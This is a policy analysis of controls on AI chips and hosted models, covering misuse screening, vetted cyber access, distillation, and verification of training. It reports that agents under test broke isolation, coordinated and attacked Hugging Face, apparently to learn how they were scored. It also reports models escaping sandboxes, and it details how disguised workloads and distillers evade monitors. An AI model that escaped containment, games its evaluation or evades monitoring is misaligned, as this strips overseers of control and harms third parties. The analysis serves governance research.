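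In 2024 the bureau created a similar scheme, which let a foreign data centre import chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it first allowed US officials to review its security and customers. Singapore could offer a stronger version by checking the data centres itself. Its inspectors can enter a building, demand company records and question directors under Singaporean law, while American officials would need permission to do any of this there. Singapore would have to turn away some customers on Washington's behalf, and would reasonably expect a dependable supply of chips in return.

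## Can the users of hosted models be supervised?

The provider of a hosted model can read every request, which is usually impossible for a company that rents out chips, but the provider also has far more people to watch. Ansari points out that customer checks were designed for a few identifiable companies that rent chips for long periods, whereas a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

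### What happens to one request

Suppose an employee of a small security firm asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a program that exploits a known flaw in a client's web server. The firm wants to prove to the client that the flaw is dangerous. A criminal might send the same request.

Anthropic first looks at the account. It may learn little more from an ordinary account than a name, an email address and a payment method. If the request comes through another company's app, Anthropic may know which app sent it but not who typed it.

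Next, smaller models called classifiers automatically screen the request and the answer, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's vetting programme, Anthropic blocks two categories of cyber request. It refuses to help anyone write ransomware, for example, because this has almost no legitimate use. By default it also refuses to exploit software flaws, but it can allow this for verified users. The firm's employee therefore gets no answer unless Anthropic has approved the firm.

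Anthropic researchers tested an early version of this screening in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They sent a model 10,000 artificial attack prompts, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers blocked hardly any additional ordinary requests, but they made the model about 24% more expensive to run. A persistent attacker can still sometimes defeat screening.

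The provider also logs the exchange so it can examine a suspicious request together with the rest of the account's activity. Human reviewers cannot read everything the classifiers flag, so software has to sort the flags first. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms for every malicious request.

If reviewers conclude that a user is malicious, the provider can suspend that user's account and any others that seem to belong to the same group.

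### Programmes for vetted users

Screening strict enough to stop criminals also obstructs the people who defend against them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some safeguards for customers they have vetted. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* gives OpenAI's figures for requests involving advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests, rising to 2.0% for customers in the lower tier of OpenAI's programme. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the upper tier may use, completed 95.0%.

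The programme is called Daybreak, and its tiers are Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out the current terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue for defensive work, Red for authorised attacks | Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| Individuals | May apply for Blue if they are at least 18 | May apply for Defense Access |
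| Identity check | Government identity document and business verification | Photo identity document, and a registration number for organisations |
| Number of users | Only approved staff | Up to 75 for Red Team and 25 for Specialized Access |
| Account security | Red requires a single company login; GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks by default | The two upper tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices |
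| Work for outside customers | Forbidden | Needs separate approval |

The security firm in the example would need Red Team Access. If it had no recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw, it would have to provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide such cases within two weeks, though demand has caused delays. The firm would then need a second approval to work for clients, who could receive its finished reports but not use the model themselves.

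Specialized Access is for teams that test the most important systems, such as power grids and the systems that transfer money between banks. Anthropic and the US government review every application together. Even these teams may not use Claude for extortion or to destroy data on a large scale, and the safeguards on biology stay in place.

These checks require much more than a name and a credit card. To get Red Team Access, a new front company would have to earn one of the recognised credentials, wait until its registration was a year old, or buy an established firm. But applicants themselves vouch for some of the security measures, including the background checks. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Its contract removes the usual limit on a customer's liability, which gives an honest firm a strong financial reason to supervise its own staff.

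The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar programme, in which OpenAI offered a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. OpenAI would first review their research and laboratory safety, and would still refuse to help them make weapons.

A capability offered to vetted users is sometimes also present in a model open to others. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra, to selected Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security laboratory Irregular found the two models roughly equal except on long tasks with many steps. Astra therefore has much of the same dangerous skill, and OpenAI depends on screening to prevent Astra's unvetted users from using it.

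Vetted access can also give defenders a head start. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. In early December OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, with early access for eligible customers and up to $25 million in cloud credits for organisations that run essential services, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

### What providers catch, and how late

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of some of the misuse they stop. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted and described more than 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month. Most used AI to speed up familiar kinds of fraud, propaganda and hacking.

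Four cases illustrate how far misuse can go before a provider stops it. Anthropic described two in reports from August and November 2025. The other two come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* and Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

| Published | What the provider caught | How far it had gone |
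|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms | At least 17 organisations attacked |
| November 2025 | Spies whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations targeted, a few of them successfully |
| August 2026 | Russian accounts posing as an Israeli think tank | The accounts had spread propaganda and taken academic papers for a website |
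| September 2026 | A campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models | 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped it |

In all four cases the provider acted after the misuse had begun. Anthropic noticed the spies in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing what they had done and banning their accounts. The extraction from OpenAI's models began in the first week of July 2026. The company stopped it on 28 July and told the public two months later.

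One reason for the delay is that each account may look harmless. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the suspicious pattern, an average of four each. OpenAI could recognise the campaign only by comparing accounts, and a pattern emerges only after enough misuse has occurred.

The reports cover only the misuse that somebody recognised, so they cannot show how much providers miss. The 40 networks OpenAI disrupted could be nearly all that existed or one in a hundred. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Victims can rarely help, because stolen data seldom reveals which model the thief used.

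A second source of information would make it possible to estimate how much misuse a provider catches. Suppose police seize some criminals' computers and find 20 accounts with one provider, which had already closed ten. This would suggest that the provider catches about half. The true rate would be lower if the police and the provider both tend to catch the most careless criminals. Authorised testers could also attempt forbidden work from ordinary accounts and count how many the provider closes, although they would learn only about the kinds of misuse they thought to try.

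### How use becomes possession

Distillation lets a user turn access to a hosted model into possession of a similar one. Without seeing the original weights, the user trains another model on the hosted model's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities. The provider can then close the user's accounts, but it cannot screen requests to the new model or switch it off.

The number of answers needed can be fairly small. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, mostly from DeepSeek's best reasoning model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error.

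In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a much larger scale. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. The company attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

OpenAI published its own figures on account bans on 20 November. It had banned thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, with a sharp rise in the summer, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). When OpenAI identifies one account in a network, it tries to ban the whole network. It says it wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, which is a more modest aim than stopping them.

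Providers also hide a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's abilities, which is why the people behind the July campaign tried to extract it. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on the full reasoning of a model as capable as Astra, and another copy on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a distiller can still learn from the answers.

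OpenAI warns that distillation copies a model's abilities without the safeguards around them. A provider could prevent this by removing a dangerous ability from its own model, since another model cannot learn from answers the first cannot give. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering training data as one common way to do this. Removing the ability would also take it away from vetted customers.

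### The six companies in the US advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations against each:

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
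| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' reasoning and of data for further training |
| StepFun | Copying of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies concluded that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

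Few people dispute that Chinese developers use distillation, but there is disagreement about how much of China's progress it explains. In their advisory, the agencies acknowledge that companies commonly distil models in legitimate work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But they call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and add that the $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on training one model excludes the cost of the distilled data. In November Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

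The available figures cannot settle this, because American providers can count the requests they attribute to a Chinese company but cannot see what it did with the answers or how good its model would have been without them. A fairer test will be possible if providers manage to cut off most distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, however, the November rule on rented chips may be partly responsible, and its effect will be difficult to separate from that of losing access to distillation.

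The agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This might spoil a copied model more effectively than a ban, which a distiller notices at once. But The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Where refused users go

People who are denied access by one provider can buy it from somebody else or download an open-weight model. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

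Resold accounts weaken identity checks, because the provider has verified the seller, not the user. The US advisory describes a grey market of resellers who help customers in China get round geographic restrictions. Johnson cites security experts who say Chinese companies have bought thousands of accounts on such markets. Vetted accounts should be harder to resell than ordinary ones, because of limits on how many people can use them and from which networks. OpenAI also forbids customers to share or sell their access and requires them to report suspected unauthorised use.

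A provider can still screen each request from a resold account and close the account, even if the name on file is wrong. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no provider can do either. A government that wants to keep some supervision over attackers should therefore worry more about them moving to open-weight models than to resold accounts.

Refusals can still be useful even if some users respond by switching to other models. The National Cyber Security Centre found that recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This could mean that providers have mostly kept their strongest cyber models from attackers, or that attackers have not needed them. In either case, the effect of a refusal depends on the task. Someone writing fraudulent emails loses almost nothing by switching to an open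 model that is a few months behind, but someone trying to break into a well-defended bank may lose a great deal, at least until open models catch up.

### The developer's own use

Customer checks do not apply to a developer's own staff or to the AI agents it runs for research. Both can use a new model before any customer does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety training.

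In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Identity checks and account bans could not have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was the user.

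Developers have to rely on containment and monitoring instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for use by customers. After the attack, OpenAI moved training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models try to get out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine a program, and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences.

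Such supervision takes a lot of computing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring increased the computing OpenAI needed during development by 20%. Other developers need it too, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI has also trained its newer cyber models to attack only the targets they have permission to attack. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a difficult task in an environment that also contains easily hacked services that are off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber attacked none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test with the Hugging Face attack in mind, and a model that has learned to avoid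 that mistake could still make a different one.

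## How much checking each lever needs

An inspector enforcing a possession control has to verify that chips are where their owner says they are. A use control requires verifying what the owner is doing with them, which can change from one minute to the next without any chip moving.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work an operator declares follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether on chips the inspectors know about or in a hidden data centre. A possession control requires counting the known chips and searching for hidden ones. A use control between rival states requires both of these as well as checks on the work itself.

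Much less checking is needed if the company that holds the chips is honest and wants to help. Most verification research deals with the harder case, in which the company itself may be cheating.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors must establish | How often | Access they need | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding chips | The registered chips are on site and there are no others | Periodic visits, with cameras in between | The building and the serial numbers | Missing a small theft or a hidden site |
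| Training models | The chips' work does not add up to a forbidden run | Monthly samples of records, or constant metering | Records, code and computers for re-running the work | Mistaking other work for training, or the reverse |
| Running models | Every copy is known, and each one has the required safeguards | Constantly | The weights' location and the content of requests | Missing a copy, or flagging harmless users |
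| Research | Nobody is developing forbidden methods | Constantly | Code, notes and staff | Missing a small group |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could be ready to count chips in less than a year, but that most methods of checking use would first require years of research. They add that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who is allowed to read the code relies less on sensors, but the code is what operators most want to keep secret.

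### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training without watching it continuously. Chips would store evidence of their work, and inspectors would examine a sample of it later:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from those weights that would change if anyone altered them.
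2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and the full weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner produces the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors re-run a few short segments of the training and compare the results with the stored weights. The match need not be exact, because hardware introduces small differences.
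6. If the transcript appears genuine, software on the same computers checks whether the run broke any rules.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and a treaty limits training runs to about 10²⁵ operations. Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit aren't evidence of a violation, so Shavit's calculation applies to a run that continues to at least twice the limit. The company would need at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its stock, to perform the second 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one from that period. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors would have to check 63 chips for a 90% chance of finding any. Repeating this every 30 days would mean checking about 770 chips a year.

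If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 240 chips to have a 90% chance of catching it, only slightly more than the 230 or so needed to detect the theft of 1% of the stock. But they would have to return every month, and checking each chip would take much more work than it does in a stock count.

The sampling is the most secure part of the scheme. Researchers had already tested re-running training segments, which they call proof of learning, but others then found ways to fake the records. Shavit calls the whole scheme a high-level design. The scheme would have to withstand an owner willing to spend more on faking a transcript than on the training itself, and Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method to future work. The scheme also detects a violation after the fact, when the owner may already have copied the weights, although inspectors could set a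 lower limit to catch runs earlier.

Scher and Thiergart point to a political obstacle, because the two sides would have to build a data centre they both trust and bring into it code that may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. An owner could also claim that its chips had been running climate simulations, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from AI training.

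### Reading power and network traffic

Since then, researchers have made progress on distinguishing training from other work. During training, chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model's weights. A chip running a finished model doesn't update the weights, which affects how much electricity it draws.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses counters built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. The counters reveal nothing about the model or its data, but an owner who controls the computer could falsify the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this problem with an external probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Both teams used labelled examples to teach software to recognise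 training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record only the work that the operator was allowed to do, and flagged anything that looked different, so the inspector needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power that a whole data centre draws. During training, that power rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results.

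| What the inspector measures | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's own counters | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training |
| Current to one chip, compared with labelled examples | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | One H200, for 23 hours | All 188 hidden episodes of training caught; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
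| Power to a whole data centre | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training caught, with false alarms 1% of the time |

These are good results for such simple measurements, but operators can disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari found that their software's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when it had not seen the method of disguise before. However, the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, only one kind of disguise defeated the data-centre meter, and it escaped detection over a full day in at most 13% of cases. In small-scale training, that disguise required about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. A company would find that very expensive, though a government might pay for it to get a model it badly wanted.

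Kimpson's method depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the inspector at least learns that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors can test the monitor by checking whether it detects known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

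False alarms would also multiply. At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, which should happen during a large training run. Nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing could be hidden, but that re-running the declared work narrowed the uncertainty considerably.

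Baker and colleagues suggest another check, in which devices intercept the network traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. These devices could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Researchers also still have to develop the traffic analysis.

Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler approach, limiting how fast data can leave a small group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but an outside connection just fast enough for a chatbot's answers and too slow for the constant exchanges of a large training run. Inspectors could then check cables and switches instead of software, which would make a use control almost as easy to verify as a possession control. The protection would weaken as developers learned to train models with less communication between groups of chips.

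### Guarantees built into chips

A chip could record its own work or block unauthorized work. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because they are closest to the work. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the basic parts. It can count its operations, check that its control software carries the maker's signature, and prove its identity with a secret key.

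These parts protect customers from hackers and from one another. Under a treaty, they would have to withstand the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart in a laboratory. One design for chips that need a renewable licence would spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each able to disable part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that 10,000 such locks would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle. In April 2026 the paper still classed chips that meter their own computing as needing research, and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. It also cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips.

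A second processor beside the AI chip might be quicker. The two would share a sealed case that destroys the chip's secrets, or the chip itself, if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Someone would first have to find those chips, so this approach also depends on a good register. Each country would also have to make sure that its rival had not built a hidden way around the guarantee.

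### Classifiers that report only violations

An operator might accept closer inspection if software did the reading. Scher describes AI systems that would review a company's code, experiment records and research documents on site. Inspectors would see only the finding, such as that a program contains a new training method, and not the program itself. Similar software could examine what users ask a model and what it answers.

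Companies already use AI to review code for bugs and to screen requests for dangerous content. They have not shown that an outsider can rely on such a system when the company wants to deceive it. The inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the code, that nobody had manipulated it with a misleading comment or document, and that it could detect a violation. They could re-run a sample of its decisions on trusted computers, much as Shavit would re-run training. This check would catch a company that altered the results, but it would not reveal code that the company never submitted.

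### Why running a model is harder to check than training one

A large training run lasts for weeks or months and produces weights that an inspector can trace back to the data and settings. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and each answer may take only a few seconds. An inspector who samples chips once a month has a good chance of catching a long training run but almost no chance of catching a particular answer.

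A rule on use is also harder to apply than a rule on possession. Whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations is a matter of arithmetic, even if the evidence is disputed. Someone judging whether an answer about a virus was dangerous has to understand both the answer and the user's likely purpose.

Scher and Thiergart set out two conditions for checking how anyone runs a particular model. Inspectors must know about every copy in use, and every copy must have the required oversight. The first condition fails permanently once somebody publishes the weights. Before then, the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres and never let them leave. They also suggest, speculatively, keeping one small part of the model in a monitored data centre, so that no copy could work without contacting it. A skilled developer might be able to reconstruct the missing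 part.

The second condition requires proof that a provider uses the model it showed to inspectors. A dishonest provider could demonstrate a version with strong safeguards and then run another for favoured customers. Ansari found that four large providers all already counted the text each request used, but none offered a cryptographic proof that a particular model had produced a particular answer. Ansari's rating implies that such proofs need another five to ten years of research. Within two or three years, providers could run models inside sealed sections of a processor that report which program is running. The hardware already exists, but Ansari found that providers had not made it available for checking hosted models.

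Checking how a model is trained is becoming a poorer substitute for checking how it is run. A developer can get better results from an existing model by letting it reason longer, try the same problem many times, or use tools and a memory. Ansari points out that legal thresholds based on training computing don't count any of this. A model could therefore pass every training inspection and acquire a dangerous ability afterwards.

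### Research that needs hardly any chips

Restrictions on research are even harder to verify, because a new training method may exist only in somebody's notes. Many experiments also need so few chips that inspectors can't find them. Even on monitored chips, a forbidden experiment may look like permitted work, because it could use the same amount of power for the same time and differ only in a few lines of code.

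Inspectors also have to judge what an idea will lead to. A technique that reduces the computing power needed to run models might also help someone train a better one. Researchers can work around a rule that covers only obvious cases, but a rule that covers everything that might be useful forbids a large part of computer science.

Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are likely to matter, few enough for interviews and targeted intelligence work. Agreements could reward informants and offer asylum to their families. The US programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full time inside the main AI companies, as US nuclear inspectors have at every American nuclear power station since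 1978.

A ban could still slow research that inspectors cannot see. Scher guesses it would reduce work on more capable AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies and investors obey the law. Many secret discoveries would also have little effect until somebody used them in a large training run, and inspectors could check the code of large runs for unfamiliar methods. These checks would not cover runs in a secret data centre.

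Automating research weakens some of these checks. A secret project with 50 scientists has 50 people who might report it. If AI systems do most of the work, a few people with some hidden chips may be able to run it. But AI systems that run on monitored chips leave records of their reasoning and code, and inspecting those records raises fewer legal objections than watching a scientist all day.

### Inspectors and budgets

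Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect training runs of around 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes 232,000 chip inspections a year and a world total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Shavit's assumption is reasonable for now, but the number of inspectors has to grow with the world's computing power.

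The estimate also depends on how strict the rule is and how fast inspectors work. Shavit assumes each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. If each checked only one a day, the agency would need about 930 inspectors. It would need about 2,300 if inspectors worked at the original speed but the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. These figures exclude the staff who would re-run the training or search for hidden data centres.

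In the early 2020s the IAEA was responsible for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. Each year it carried out about 3,000 inspections and spent roughly €150 million from its regular budget on safeguards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had a somewhat larger budget, $191 million in 2024, but this had to cover licensing and enforcement for thousands of kinds of goods. It made well over 1,000 end-use checks a year, in which officials find out whether a foreign buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised. It had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

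An official making an end-use check at a data centre can count the chips in an afternoon, but can learn little in that time about how they were used over the previous six months. To enforce its rules on rented computing by inspection, the bureau will need more people with different skills. Otherwise, it will have to depend on data centres to report on themselves.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate does

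Use controls can also involve far more people than any inspectorate could visit. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are dangerous, and screens them all with software that catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The software would correctly flag 90 dangerous customers, but it would also flag 9,999 innocent people, 1% of the other 999,900. Fewer than one flagged customer in 100 would be dangerous, even though the software is right about 99% of the time. If a reviewer needs two hours for each case and works 1,600 hours a year, one round of screening would occupy about 13 reviewers for a year. Monthly screening would require about 150.

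| False-alarm rate | Harmless customers flagged per round | Share of flagged customers who are dangerous | Reviewers for monthly screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 16 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 151 |
| 3.06% | 30,600 | 0.3% | 460 |

The last row uses the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for their software, which distinguishes training from other work. Detecting dangerous purposes is harder, so a screen for them could well do worse.

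The provider could reduce the work by keeping a record of whom it had cleared, though a customer may become dangerous later. It could also apply a second test to everyone the first one flags. If that test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, only about 180 customers would remain, of whom 81 would be dangerous. In practice the errors would overlap, because a laboratory that studies toxins for a good reason is likely to look suspicious on both tests.

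Screening fewer customers helps more reliably. If only 1,000 of the million rent large clusters, a screen limited to them would produce about ten false alarms per round, and one reviewer could investigate each alarm thoroughly. This works for dangers that need a lot of computing, but it would miss nearly all of the 100 dangerous customers if they only want a few answers from a chatbot.

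## What each lever costs in privacy and dependence

Checking how people use chips and models usually means collecting information about them. It also leaves them dependent on whoever holds the chips or the model. Rules about possession require collecting less information, but they leave the most powerful technology with a few companies and governments, which can be dangerous even if they never monitor anyone.

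### From sale records to chat logs

Both levers produce records. The table ranks these from least to most revealing about an ordinary person.

| Record | What it reveals | Who usually holds it | How long | Who can demand it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Which company bought how many | Manufacturers and dealers | Five years for exports | The Commerce Department |
| Chip location | Roughly where the chips are | The manufacturer | No general rule | The Commerce Department, if the Chip Security Act passes |
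| Customer identity | Names, addresses, owners, means of payment | The cloud company or model provider | Two years after the account's last use, under the 2024 proposal | Investigators with a subpoena |
| Amount of use | Computing consumed, and when | The cloud company or model provider | As long as its accounts require | Investigators with a subpoena or court order |
| Content of use | Questions, answers, code and documents | The provider of a hosted model | From no time at all to indefinitely | Police, normally with a warrant, and opponents in a lawsuit if a judge agrees |

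The order can differ from one user to another. A journalist hiding from a hostile government may have more to fear from an identity check than from a log of anonymous questions. A drug company may worry most about its usage figures, since a rival could infer from a sudden rise that the company is training a new model.

### Does controlling possession protect privacy?

Counting the chips in a large data centre reveals almost nothing about individuals. It also doesn't show who is behind a purchase, so officials trying to stop smuggling have to trace buyers and their owners. US investigators demanded Nvidia's records of its sales to Megaspeed, and an exporter of H200s to China has to list some of the buyer's intended remote users. Nvidia's location software collects data from inside customers' servers. So far these demands have mainly affected companies.

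Controls on possession would intrude on individuals' privacy if the thresholds came down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts nearly everyone because its threshold starts at 16 H100s, but at the rate of algorithmic progress they cite, the threshold would have to fall below two H100s after two years to stay equally strict. Inspectors would then have to register hobbyists and small laboratories, and might have to search homes.

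Possession controls can also push people towards less private ways of using AI. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves no record with any provider. If a government stopped developers from publishing weights, people who wanted the latest models would have to send their questions to a company that might store them.

### Objections to the 2024 cloud rule

A use control with no minimum size can require providers to collect a lot of data. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal on cloud customers, which had no such minimum, would have required providers to keep identity and payment details and the time of every visit by a foreign customer. In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but objected that these records would themselves attract hackers.

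Americans would have lost some privacy too, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone. An American driving licence does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, so many customers would have had to show a passport or green card. The group expected providers to keep copies of these documents in case of an audit, and asked the department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly.

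It also argued that the duty to report foreigners who trained certain large models was illegal. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain such customer records.

The department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. A bank has more to investigate than a company renting out a small server, so these figures are probably too high for cloud companies. But a 20-minute check is unlikely to expose a skilled front company. The coalition also quoted a presidential advisory committee that thought such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

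These industry groups had an interest in avoiding the expense, but the civil-liberties group shared their main complaint that the rule would collect too much from too many people. A high threshold for computing power would resolve most of that complaint. The November 2026 rule applies to Chinese companies that use the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and no private individual rents that much. However, a high threshold would not stop somebody who needs only a chatbot's answers.

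### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. According to OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the court ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them.

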